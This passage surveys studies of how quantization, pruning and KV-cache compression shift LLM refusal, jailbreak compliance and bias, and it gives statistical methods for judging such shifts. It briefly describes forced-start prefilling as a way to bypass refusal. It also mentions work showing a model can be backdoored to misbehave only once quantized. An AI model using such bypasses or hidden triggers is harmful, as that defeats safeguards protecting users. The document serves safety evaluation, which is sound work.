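Kaya tested fewer models but controlled the comparison more tightly. Kaya took three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, gave the same prompts to each BF16 original and its compressed copies, and wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them. Kaya measured the *paired shift*, which is the change in a rate between the original and a compressed copy on the same prompts.

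Kaya used two settings. In the *forced start*, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and the model continued it, which tests how easily someone can bypass refusal. In the *free start*, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and generated the whole reply. The table shows the change in the percentage of replies that an AI judge rated as complying with the prompt. The copies used Apple's MLX software and its default 4-bit format.

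| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the two shifts in bold were statistically significant, and they had opposite signs. Under a forced start, 68 of Qwen2.5-3B's replies became harmful and 33 stopped being harmful. Under a free start, 13 of Llama-3.2-3B's replies became compliant and 54 stopped being compliant. The 8-bit null variants also changed 3% to 10% of labels, but about equally in both directions.

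Counting changed labels would have been almost useless for measuring the effect of compression here, because sampling alone changed nearly as many. When Kaya switched on sampling, two runs of the original Llama model disagreed on 18.9% of forced-start prompts, and the original and its 4-bit copy disagreed on 19.4%.

Llama's lower compliance seems to come from refusing more requests written in the style of a jailbreak, rather than from recognising harm better. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in that style, while it refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance. A safety test therefore needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, because lower compliance alone doesn't mean that compression made a model safer.

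### Rounding error compared with random error of the same size

Kaya then asked whether any error of that size would have shifted the models in the same way. Let $E$ be the rounding error, the difference between each 4-bit weight and the original. If rounding moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.10, its error is −0.02. Kaya built full-precision models with artificial errors of the same overall size:

- The *mirror* reverses every error, so that weight becomes 0.14.
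- Three *shuffled* models keep the same errors but assign them to different weights within each group of 64.
- Three *Gaussian* models replace the errors with random numbers.

If 4-bit rounding weakened refusal simply by disturbing the weights, the shuffled and Gaussian models should have shifted in the same direction as the real copy. On average they barely shifted at all, by +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. The mirror's estimated shift had the opposite sign to the real copy's. Kaya also scaled the real error to half and double its size:

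| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

A simple approximation accounts for this pattern. Let $g_i$ be the effect of a small increase in weight $i$ on the model's tendency to comply. The total effect of the error is then about

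$$\sum_i g_i E_i.$$

Changing the sign of $E$ changes the sign of the sum, and halving $E$ halves the sum. If the errors are random, the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. The number of bits per weight largely determines how big the errors are, but not whether their effects add up or cancel.

Individual random errors could still change refusal, and two errors of equal size could change it in opposite directions. One Gaussian version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 6.5 percentage points more often than the original, and one shuffled version complied 7.3 points less often. Both real copies shifted further than any of their six random counterparts, but Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the real copy had already shown a shift. The experiment therefore can't establish that rounding is generally worse than random error.

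Different 4-bit formats also gave different results on the same model:

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLX 8-bit | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| llama.cpp 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MLX default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 (4-bit floating point) | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

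Neither the label "4-bit" nor the exact storage size is enough to predict how refusal will change. The AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B is the same size as the default copy but shows no detectable shift in refusal. For Qwen2.5-3B, an MLX copy at 5.00 bits per weight shifted by +4.1 points, while the llama.cpp copy at 5.00 bits did not shift significantly.

Likelihood didn't reliably predict changes in refusal behaviour either. Kaya measured how much probability each copy gave to the original's replies to harmless prompts. MXFP4 did worst on this measure in all three models, but it didn't shift Qwen2.5-3B's refusals. The half-size error in Llama-3.2-3B raised the average log-loss by only 0.005 per token, which a perplexity check would probably miss, but the model's compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points.

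The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B had a different fault that a refusal count would also miss. In 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts, it failed to stop and generated the user's next message. An evaluator should read some replies as well as count their labels.

Examining a network's internals hasn't yet replaced testing its refusals directly. Refusal in many chat models depends heavily on a single direction in their internal vectors. Kadadekar found that this direction stayed almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, even in copies that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya instead measured how far each copy's internal state moved along the direction. The real 4-bit copies moved as expected, but so did several copies whose behaviour hadn't changed.

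### How a judge's mistakes affect the comparison

AI judges make mistakes, and comparing two models on the same prompts doesn't always cancel them out. Abbas and colleagues separate the effect of a constant error rate from that of one that changes with compression. Let $\pi$ be the true share of harmful replies, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and $c$ the share of harmless replies that it correctly labels harmless. With subscripts for the reference and the variant, the measured shift is

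$$(s_{\text{ref}} + c_{\text{ref}} - 1)(\pi_{\text{var}} - \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \pi_{\text{var}}(s_{\text{var}} - s_{\text{ref}}) + (1 - \pi_{\text{var}})(c_{\text{ref}} - c_{\text{var}}).$$

If the judge is equally accurate on both models, only the first term remains. A judge that catches 60% of harmful replies and is right about 95% of harmless ones has a multiplier of 0.60 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.55, so it measures a true rise of 10 points in harmful replies as 5.5 points. As long as the judge is better than chance, error rates that are the same for both models can shrink the measured shift but can't reverse it.

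The other terms matter if compression changes how easy the replies are to judge. Suppose the true harmful rate falls from 30% to 25%, but the variant's replies are blunter, so the judge detects 80% of its harmful replies instead of 60%. The first term is −2.75 points and the second is +5, so the measured harmful rate rises by 2.25 points even though the true rate fell.

Kaya's hand labels show how large these errors can be. For Qwen2.5-3B under a forced start, the measured shift was +6.2 points with the main AI judge, +11.0 with a second AI judge and +19.4 with the hand labels. Most of the copy's replies were cut off at the 128-token limit, and many had only begun to comply by then. Kaya tended to count those as harmful, while the main judge usually did so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself.

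The hand-label figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya labelled every pair of replies that the judge had labelled differently, but only 25 of the 393 pairs that it had labelled harmless on both sides. Each of those 25 represented about 16 prompts, so changing one label could move the estimate by almost three points. Based on the hand labels, the judge seems to have caught about half of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 4% of the harmless ones. If those rates were the same for both copies, the measured 6.2 points would correspond to a true shift of about 14.

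An evaluator can check for these problems by labelling a sample of each model's replies by hand and calculating the judge's error rates for each model. The sample should include pairs that the judge labelled the same, because the evaluator would otherwise not find replies that it failed to flag in both models. Hiding which model wrote each reply, as Kaya did, prevents the labeller from favouring one of them.

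### Bias in short answers and open-ended ones

A model can avoid a social stereotype in a multiple-choice test and then write one in a longer answer. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested copies of Qwen3.6-27B in both formats. The multiple-choice test was BBQ, which asks about people from different social groups. The text of its ambiguous questions doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". The open-ended test used 320 ordinary requests in eight languages, such as one for advice about late-paying tenants. The model could answer these with or without a stereotype, and a judge decided whether each answer contained one.

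| Measure | 16 bits per weight | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 97.9% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Right on ambiguous BBQ questions | 97.2% | 97.0% | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| Stereotype in open answer (Claude Sonnet 5 as judge) | not run | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Stereotype in open answer (Qwen3-8B as judge) | not run | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

Scores on the short tests hardly changed, even at about one bit per weight. On the open-ended requests, Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, labelled about a quarter of the answers as containing a stereotype at every level of compression tested. Qwen3-8B, a judge from the same family as the model under test, labelled far fewer, but its count nearly doubled with compression. Ferrara treats this rise as the less certain claim because it depends on the choice of judge.

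A larger gap in the table is that Ferrara didn't run the open-ended test at full precision. The results show that short tests can miss stereotypes in longer answers, but they don't show that compression caused those stereotypes, because the original model might have produced just as many.

A second open-ended test, CEB, gives better evidence of a rise in bias. As precision fell from 5.2 to 2.8 bits per weight, the share of continuations judged biased rose from 13.5% to 23.0% with Claude as the judge and from 3.5% to 21.9% with Qwen3-8B, based on about 960 answers at each level. The test covered only one model and again lacked a full-precision baseline.

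Ferrara suggests that the two kinds of behaviour have different margins. Safety training directly rewards refusing an obviously harmful request, so the model refuses by a wide margin. It rarely trains a model to avoid unprompted stereotypes in ordinary advice, so that margin may be narrow. If compression shifts margins randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a decision with margin $m$ changes with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling $\sigma$ raises that probability from 0.003% to 2.3% for a margin of four times the original $\sigma$, and from 16% to 31% for a margin equal to the original $\sigma$.

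The theory fits the flat refusal rates in Ferrara's tests, but it doesn't guarantee that refusal survives compression in general. Jailbreaks and forced starts are designed to narrow the margin. The formula also assumes that compression raises margins as often as it lowers them, but Kaya found two compressed copies in which rounding error shifted the margins of many prompts in the same direction.

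Letting Qwen3.6-27B reason before answering roughly halved its stereotype rate, as scored by Qwen3-8B, but made almost no difference for Gemma-4-31B. An evaluator should test with the same reasoning setting that the deployed system will use.

### Newly stereotyped answers

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, found that compression can change even a model's answers to multiple-choice bias tests. They gave 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions to three models with 4 to 7 billion weights and sampled five answers to each question. They then took the questions on which the BF16 original never chose the stereotype and counted how many drew at least one stereotyped answer from the compressed copy.

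| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |

Perplexity was a poor guide to which model would change most. It rose much more in Qwen2.5-7B than in Mistral-7B, but Mistral-7B began giving stereotyped answers to about three times as large a share of the questions.

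This count can only detect deterioration, because it starts from questions on which the original never gave a stereotyped answer. Rerunning the original with new random seeds would probably also produce a few stereotyped answers. The 8-bit copies give a rough idea of that noise level, and the 4-bit and 3-bit figures are well above it. On questions where the originals usually chose the stereotype, the 3-bit copies chose it less often.

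Averaged over the three models, the share of "unknown" answers fell 13.3 points, from 76.4% in the originals to 63.1% at 3 bits. Stereotyped answers and answers naming the other person in the question rose by almost equal amounts, from 17.5% to 24.2% and from 6.1% to 12.7% respectively.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression makes models fall back on stereotypes learned in early training. But a simpler explanation fits the averages at least as well. The 3-bit models may have become worse at withholding judgement and guessed more often. Users would see more stereotyped answers either way, but an evaluator who reported only the answers that became stereotyped would make the change look more one-sided than it was.

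### Why safety audits disagree

Published audits disagree about whether quantization harms safety, in large part because they test different things. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) applied the same quantization methods to two models and had an AI judge score their replies to 1,067 difficult safety questions. The table shows the percentage of safe replies from the original models and their 4-bit copies.

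| Model | Original | AWQ | QUIK | QuIP# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 84.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.8 | 83.1 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

QUIK, which keeps the most sensitive parts of the weights at higher precision, was the safest method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. Anyone who audited only one of these models would have chosen the wrong method for the other. According to Kaya, the audit has since grown to 66 quantized variants, and no method has been consistently the safest.

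The measured loss of safety also depends on the prompts. The AWQ copy of Llama lost 3.6 points on the difficult set but only 0.6 on an older, easier one. A multiple-choice safety test was even less sensitive, because it tests whether a model can identify the safe option rather than whether it refuses harmful requests. Kharinaev and colleagues included a version of Llama whose ability to refuse had been deliberately removed. It scored 73.9% on the multiple-choice test, the same as the original, although only 63% of its replies to the difficult questions were safe, compared with 93% for the original.

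Audits also differ in how they count broken replies. Five human experts judged 7.4% of the original Llama's replies unsafe, compared with 13.5% of those from a 2-bit QuIP# copy, a rise of 6.1 points. The share of safe replies fell by more, 11.8 points, because another 6.3% of the copy's replies were gibberish or repetition. The AI judge, which sorted replies only into safe and unsafe, measured a fall of 8.8 points. Counting incoherent replies separately keeps general damage from being mistaken for a change in safety.

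Audits of the same model and compression method can disagree. In Kadadekar's tests, the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 20.9 percentage points less often than the original. In Kaya's, a GPTQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often than the original. The two studies used different quantization software, prompts and ways of counting refusals, and each GPTQ copy has its own rounding errors. Each result could be correct for the copy it describes, but a developer could not use either one to predict how a third copy will behave.

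The original model's good behaviour does not guarantee that the compressed model will behave well. Work cited by Kaya shows that someone can prepare a model to misbehave only after it is quantized.

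## Finding the compression level at which behaviour breaks

A developer who has tested one compressed copy still doesn't know how close it is to failing. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the KV cache of Google's Gemma-2-9B and counted how many of its refusals of harmful requests turned into compliance. The model lost 0.4% of its refusals at 4 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits. A developer who tested only the 4-bit cache would have had no sign of the collapse at 2 bits, and drawing a straight line from the 16-bit original to the 2-bit result would have predicted a loss of about 79% at 4 bits.

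Comparing the original network with a single quantized copy gives only two points, which fit a gradual decline and a sudden break equally well. Rath and Maliakkal make this criticism of earlier bias studies, most of which tested only one quantized copy.

### Running a sweep

A *sweep* measures one model at a series of compression levels:

1. Fix the model, prompts, engine, attention code, batch size, quantization method and judge, so that only the compression level changes.
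2. Run the reference and a null variant.
3. Build copies at widely spaced levels, such as 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2 bits, or 10%, 30% and 50% of weights pruned. Note the actual bits per weight of each.
4. Record every measure on every copy: total variation, token flips, answers gained and lost, confidence in newly wrong answers, refusals gained and lost on harmful and harmless prompts, and broken replies.
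5. Find the neighbouring levels between which a measure changes most, and test more levels between them.

Xu and colleagues followed the last step when they tested how well Qwen2.5-7B obeys formatting instructions:

| Cache precision | Prompts passed | Originally passed prompts that now fail |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 69.5% | – |
| 8-bit | 59.9% | 23.1% |
| 7-bit | 31.1% | 59.6% |
| 6-bit | 16.8% | 77.4% |
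| 4-bit | 16.6% | 78.5% |

The added 7-bit run shows that the fall is steep but spread over two bits. Xu and colleagues ran it in a separate session, where the 16-bit model passed only 64.0% of prompts. Measured against that 16-bit rerun, the 7-bit failure rate is 56.4% instead of 59.6%. An evaluator who adds a compression level later should therefore rerun the reference model in the same session.

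Switching format families partway through a sweep can create false bends in the curve. Rababah and colleagues swept two families of llama.cpp formats, and for Llama-3.1-8B the older 5-bit format had nearly the same perplexity (8.34) as the newer 4-bit one (8.35). A curve that mixed the two would make the fifth bit appear to add almost nothing.

The choice of prompts affects how early a sweep detects damage. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found that they made their largest errors on much the same web texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. An evaluator could therefore use the inputs that one badly damaged copy handles worst to detect damage early in other copies, but would still need a random sample to estimate overall rates.

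### Why a curve can look like a cliff

Removing one bit roughly doubles the spacing between the values a weight can take. With evenly spaced values, the spacing grows 17-fold from 8 bits to 4, then 2.1-fold from 4 to 3 and 2.3-fold from 3 to 2. Damage that is only proportional to the rounding error will therefore appear to rise abruptly when plotted against the number of bits.

It is useful to check whether damage grows faster than the error, as it did in Rath and Maliakkal's tests. From 4 bits to 3, the share of questions that drew newly stereotyped answers rose by a factor of 6.2 for Phi-3.5-mini, 3.2 for Mistral-7B and 2.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. They also fitted a logistic regression, but it assumes that each bit has the same effect on the odds of a stereotyped answer, so it can confirm a trend but can't locate a threshold. It implies that going from 16 bits to 8 matters eight times as much as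 going from 4 to 3, which is the opposite of what the counts show.

Margins alone can produce this acceleration, because doubling a random error can much more than double the chance of changing a decision that has a large margin.

### Correctness agreement from 8 bits to 2

At each compression level, Rababah and colleagues measured correctness agreement, the share of questions that both the original and the compressed copy get right. The table gives their results on ARC, a set of school science questions, for the newer llama.cpp formats and the standard 8-bit one.

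| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 5-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 50.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 51.0% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.8% | 68.2% | 67.9% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

Every model lost more agreement from 3 to 2 bits than from 8 to 3 bits. The break is clear for Llama-3.2-3B and Vicuna but doubtful for Mistral-7B, because its total loss relative to 8 bits grew from 1.1 points at 3 bits to 2.5 points at 2 bits, about as fast as the rounding error grew.

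Judging by the perplexity figures, the original models probably ran under different conditions from the copies, so the absolute values in the table are unreliable. The shape of each curve is more trustworthy because all the copies share that problem. On ARC, agreement and accuracy fell together, although Rababah and colleagues argue that agreement deteriorates first. For Llama-3.2-3B, going from 4 bits to 3 lowered agreement by 2.1 points and accuracy by 1.6 points.

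Other tests showed less of a break. On HellaSwag, agreement fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points from 3 bits to 2. On Winogrande, which offers two options per question, every copy scored between 49.9% and 52.1%. The models were already close to guessing, so that test couldn't have shown a break.

Rababah and colleagues also looked for the most sensitive parts of the network. In attention, a model matches each token's *query* against the *keys* of earlier tokens to decide which of them to use, then draws information from their *values*. At 3 bits, the distribution of the query and key weights moved far from the original (a KL divergence above 5), while that of the value and output weights hardly changed. At 2 bits, the divergence was only about 0.75 for all four, but the models behaved worse, so this statistic is a poor guide to how much compression damages behaviour. The pattern may also come partly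 from llama.cpp's mixed formats, which store some attention weights more precisely than others.

When Xu and colleagues rounded only the cached keys and left the values alone, they still saw 76% to 102% of the damage to refusals in eight of nine models.

### Refusal as the cache shrinks

The main experiment covered 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. It left the weights unchanged and rounded the cached keys and values, using a separate scale for each token. The models then answered 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a classifier called WildGuard labelled each reply as refusal or compliance. The last four columns give the share of the original model's refusals that became compliance.

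| Model | Original refuses | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 63.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 12.0% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.9% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 14.5% | 91.6% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 50.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 11.7% | 82.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 6.1% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 82.5% |
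| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 10.0% | 15.8% | 33.3% | 95.8% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 44.1% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 38.3% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 3.0% | 13.3% | 56.6% | 86.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63.1% | 2.5% | 15.8% | 62.9% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 3.5% | 85.5% | 66.0% | 86.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B broke between 8 and 4 bits, DeepSeek-7B and Phi-3.5-mini between 4 and 3, and Gemma-2-9B between 3 and 2, so no single precision below 8 bits separates safe from unsafe compression for all four models.

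Random errors that push margins up as often as down could flip at most half of a model's refusals. Losing more than 80% of refusals therefore points to a more general failure. Gemma's perplexity rose from 7.7 to 2,589 at 2 bits, so an ordinary quality check would also have caught that collapse. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao et al., 2026) describes a similar division in quantized models generally, between failures where the computation still works but errors accumulate and failures where the computation itself breaks down. *Quantization Error Propagation* (Arai and Ichikawa, 2025) examines one source of accumulation, which is that rounding errors grow from layer to layer, especially at low precision.

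It isn't clear what the replies looked like after a collapse. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity at 4 bits was about 45,000, which suggests gibberish. WildGuard labelled 97.2% of the model's replies to harmless prompts as refusals, but only 10.0% of its replies to AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Yet human labellers, who were told to count garbled text as refusal, found almost the same loss rate as WildGuard. At compression levels past the bend, an evaluator should read a sample of replies before interpreting the labels.

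The more worrying changes appear before the model collapses. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, but the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had refused before compression.

### Net rates and paired flips

Llama-3.1-8B appeared to become safer at 3 bits, because its refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | 3-bit cache: refuses | 3-bit cache: complies | Total |
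|---|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 184 | 25 | 209 |
| **Original complies** | 61 | 50 | 111 |
| **Total** | 245 | 75 | 320 |

The compressed model refused 61 harmful requests that the original had answered, and answered 25 that the original had refused. Someone who saw only the net refusal rate would miss those 25. Refusals of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous also rose from 7.6% to 30.4%, so the overall increase in refusals isn't evidence of better judgement.

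Lost and gained refusals can also nearly cancel out. On AdvBench, Mistral-7B refused 63.1% of requests originally and 63.5% with a 3-bit cache, although it lost 56 of its original 328 refusals and gained 58 new ones.

Counting only lost refusals would overstate the harm from compression. At 8 bits, Mixtral-8x7B lost 12 of its 120 HarmBench refusals but gained 8 others, a net loss of 4. Near ties could account for most of these changes. An evaluator needs the losses, gains and net change at every compression step, alongside the same three figures for a null variant.

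In bias tests of 50 quantized models, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. The 4-bit models had four to six times as many behavioural changes as more mildly quantized ones.

### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Different kinds of compression damage different abilities first. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, quantization and *distillation*, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original, on more than 40 datasets. The table gives the percentage of the original's score that each compressed copy kept, with Llama-3.1-8B first and Qwen2.5-7B second. The distillation method was Minitron-Width for Llama and Low-Rank Clone for Qwen.

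| Method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of weights pruned (Wanda) | 83.7 / 90.4 | 40.2 / 79.2 | 73.0 / 84.4 | 100.7 / 76.7 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 99.9 / 99.1 | 81.2 / 99.1 | 89.4 / 91.1 | 84.4 / 86.8 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 99.8 / 99.0 | 87.4 / 95.4 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 98.0 / 93.1 |
| Distilled model | 95.1 / 91.9 | 61.4 / 57.3 | 44.7 / 91.1 | 84.2 / 71.9 |

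All of these copies would have looked usable on knowledge tests alone. Reasoning scores fell much further than knowledge scores under pruning and distillation. Safety scores tracked neither, and their rank correlation with overall performance was −0.04 across 17 combinations of model and method. A moderate correlation is still possible with so small a sample, but the pruning results show that retained abilities don't reliably predict safety. Pruning left Llama's safety score intact and cut Qwen's by nearly a quarter, although Qwen kept more of its abilities.

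Von Rad and colleagues tested only one or two settings per method, so their results can't show the compression level at which a method breaks. The settings also saved different amounts of memory. The 4-bit Llama files took 5.4 GB and the distilled model 8.5 GB, but the pruned model took the same 15 GB as the original because its file still stored the zeroed weights.

Results also depend on how a pruning method is applied. Some GPUs can run a pruned network faster if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Imposing that pattern still removed half of the weights, but it reduced the share of knowledge that Llama kept under Wanda from 83.7% to 61.1%. With SparseGPT, another pruning method, tuning on reasoning problems instead of web text raised the pruned Llama's score on school maths from 36.9% to 55%.

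### Search models between 3 and 2 bits

Text-embedding models, which don't generate text, show a sharp break. They turn each document and query into a vector, and a search engine ranks documents by how closely their vectors match the query's. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested eight of these models in *Quantize by Drift* and counted a compressed copy as usable if it kept at least half of the original's ranking quality.

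All eight models were usable with every part of the network at 3 bits, and the five models used to develop the method kept 86% to 94% of their quality. The researchers then set a memory budget halfway between the 2-bit and 3-bit sizes, which was too small for 3 bits throughout. At this budget, uniform precision failed on all eight models. EmbeddingGemma kept only 4% of its original quality, and mxbai-large scored 5.30.

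Dividing the same amount of memory unevenly across the network changed the compression level at which some of the models broke. Han and colleagues quantized one part of each network at a time, measured how far the output vectors moved, and gave more bits to the parts that caused the most movement. With that allocation, mxbai-large scored 28.84 within the same memory budget. But five of the eight models failed under every allocation in the main comparison.

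Measured drift was much more useful for avoiding a collapse than for refining a copy that already worked. At the 3-bit budget, on the three models held back for the final test, the drift-based allocation moved the vectors less than uniform precision did but scored about one point lower.

### Why one model's safe setting does not transfer

Larger models usually tolerate lower precision better. *Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that 4-bit GPTQ lowered the average score over six benchmarks by 10.1 points for Llama-3.2-1B but only 0.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. Large models can still break, though, and using more bits is not always safer. Llama-3.1-405B's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, fell from 60.0 to 18.2 with 8-bit SmoothQuant, but only to 59.1 with 4-bit GPTQ.

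The breaking point also depends on how the method sets its scales. KIVI, a cache quantizer, gives each dimension of the keys its own scale, so outliers in one dimension don't make the rounding of the others coarser. At 2 bits, it reduced Gemma-2-9B's loss of AdvBench refusals from 91.8% to 2.9%. Behaviour can break even at a nominal 8 bits. On the vLLM engine, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache format and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% with the evenly spaced 8-bit rounding in the simulation.

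The same compressed copy can pass one task and fail another. The 405B model's 4-bit AWQ copy lost 1.4 points on MMLU-Pro but 28.7 on following instructions. On tasks with at least 64,000 tokens of input or with long outputs, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) found that 8-bit quantization reduced accuracy by about 0.8% on average, while 4-bit methods reduced it substantially more. A sweep on short questions could therefore place the break at too low a bit width.

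### What counts as an aggressive setting

No bit width is aggressive for every model, so the term needs a measured definition. A setting is *aggressive* if it is at or beyond the bend in the model's own curve. For quantization, the bend is the first step at which losses exceed the null variant's and grow clearly faster than the rounding error. In the HarmBench results, a 2-bit cache is aggressive for Gemma-2-9B, a 3-bit cache for DeepSeek-7B, and a 4-bit cache for Qwen2.5-7B.

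This definition depends on the shape of the curve, not the amount of harm, so a setting short of the bend can still be unacceptable. Mistral-7B's losses rose fairly slowly from 8 bits to 3, so its clearest bend is at 2 bits, but it had already lost a fifth of its refusals at 4. Some curves have no bend. When Kaya halved and doubled the rounding error in Llama-3.2-3B's weights, the shift in compliance roughly halved and doubled with it. A fixed cutoff doesn't require a bend, but Han and colleagues' cutoff of half the original quality would be far too lenient for refusals.

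The location of the bend also depends on which behaviour the evaluator measures and how closely spaced the tested compression levels are. In a sweep of Qwen2.5-7B at only 8 and 4 bits, the bend would appear at 4 bits, but it appears at 7 bits in the instruction-following results. Perplexity, accuracy and refusals can each bend at a different level, so the label should follow the earliest bend among the behaviours that matter for the intended use. The label applies only to the compression method tested, because a copy with the same number of bits can break earlier if it was made with different software or tuning text.

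## Setting thresholds and deciding whether to deploy

An evaluator who uses a measured shift to decide whether to deploy a compressed copy first needs to know how precise the measurement is and how large a shift would be unacceptable, and statistics can help only with the precision.

### Testing a shift on the same prompts

Suppose a reference and a variant receive the same 1,000 harmful prompts:

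| | Variant refuses | Variant complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference refuses | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Reference complies | 12 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 932 | 68 | 1,000 |

The variant lost 30 refusals and gained 12, a shift of −1.8 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain this shift, using only the 42 prompts on which the models differ. If compression had no net effect, each of these prompts would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur only 0.8% of the time (p = 0.008). The shift is therefore probably real.

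An evaluator who had only the two totals, 950 and 932, and treated them as separate samples would get p = 0.09 and might dismiss the shift. Pairing is more sensitive because it removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes this case for accuracy tests and proposes an exact one-sided McNemar test, which detects only deterioration and would give p = 0.004 here. The evaluator should choose the one-sided version before seeing which way the results went.

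The size of the shift also needs an interval. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains among $n$ prompts, the standard error of the shift is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n},$$

which is 0.65 points in the example. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, from −2.9 to −0.7 points.

A *bootstrap* gives an interval for measures whose intervals have no simple formula, such as mean KL or a change in calibration error. The evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 90% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to keep both models' results for a prompt together to preserve the benefit of pairing.

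### No significant change or shown to be equivalent

A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small. In Kaya's forced-start test, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B showed no significant shift with either the AI judge's labels or the hand labels. But the 90% interval ran from −3.0 to +3.0 points with the judge's labels and from −9.1 to +10.7 with the hand labels. Only the interval from the judge's labels was narrow enough to rule out a shift of more than 5 points.

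To show that two models are *equivalent*, an evaluator chooses a margin, the largest acceptable shift in either direction, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies within it. This combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out too large a fall and one to rule out too large a rise. Each test has a 5% error rate, which is why the interval is 90% rather than 95%.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) applied this method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. An AI judge rated replies from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points before the main run. Over 220 prompts, a 4-bit copy scored 0.01 points above the original and was equivalent within that margin, while a 3-bit copy scored 0.70 points below the original.

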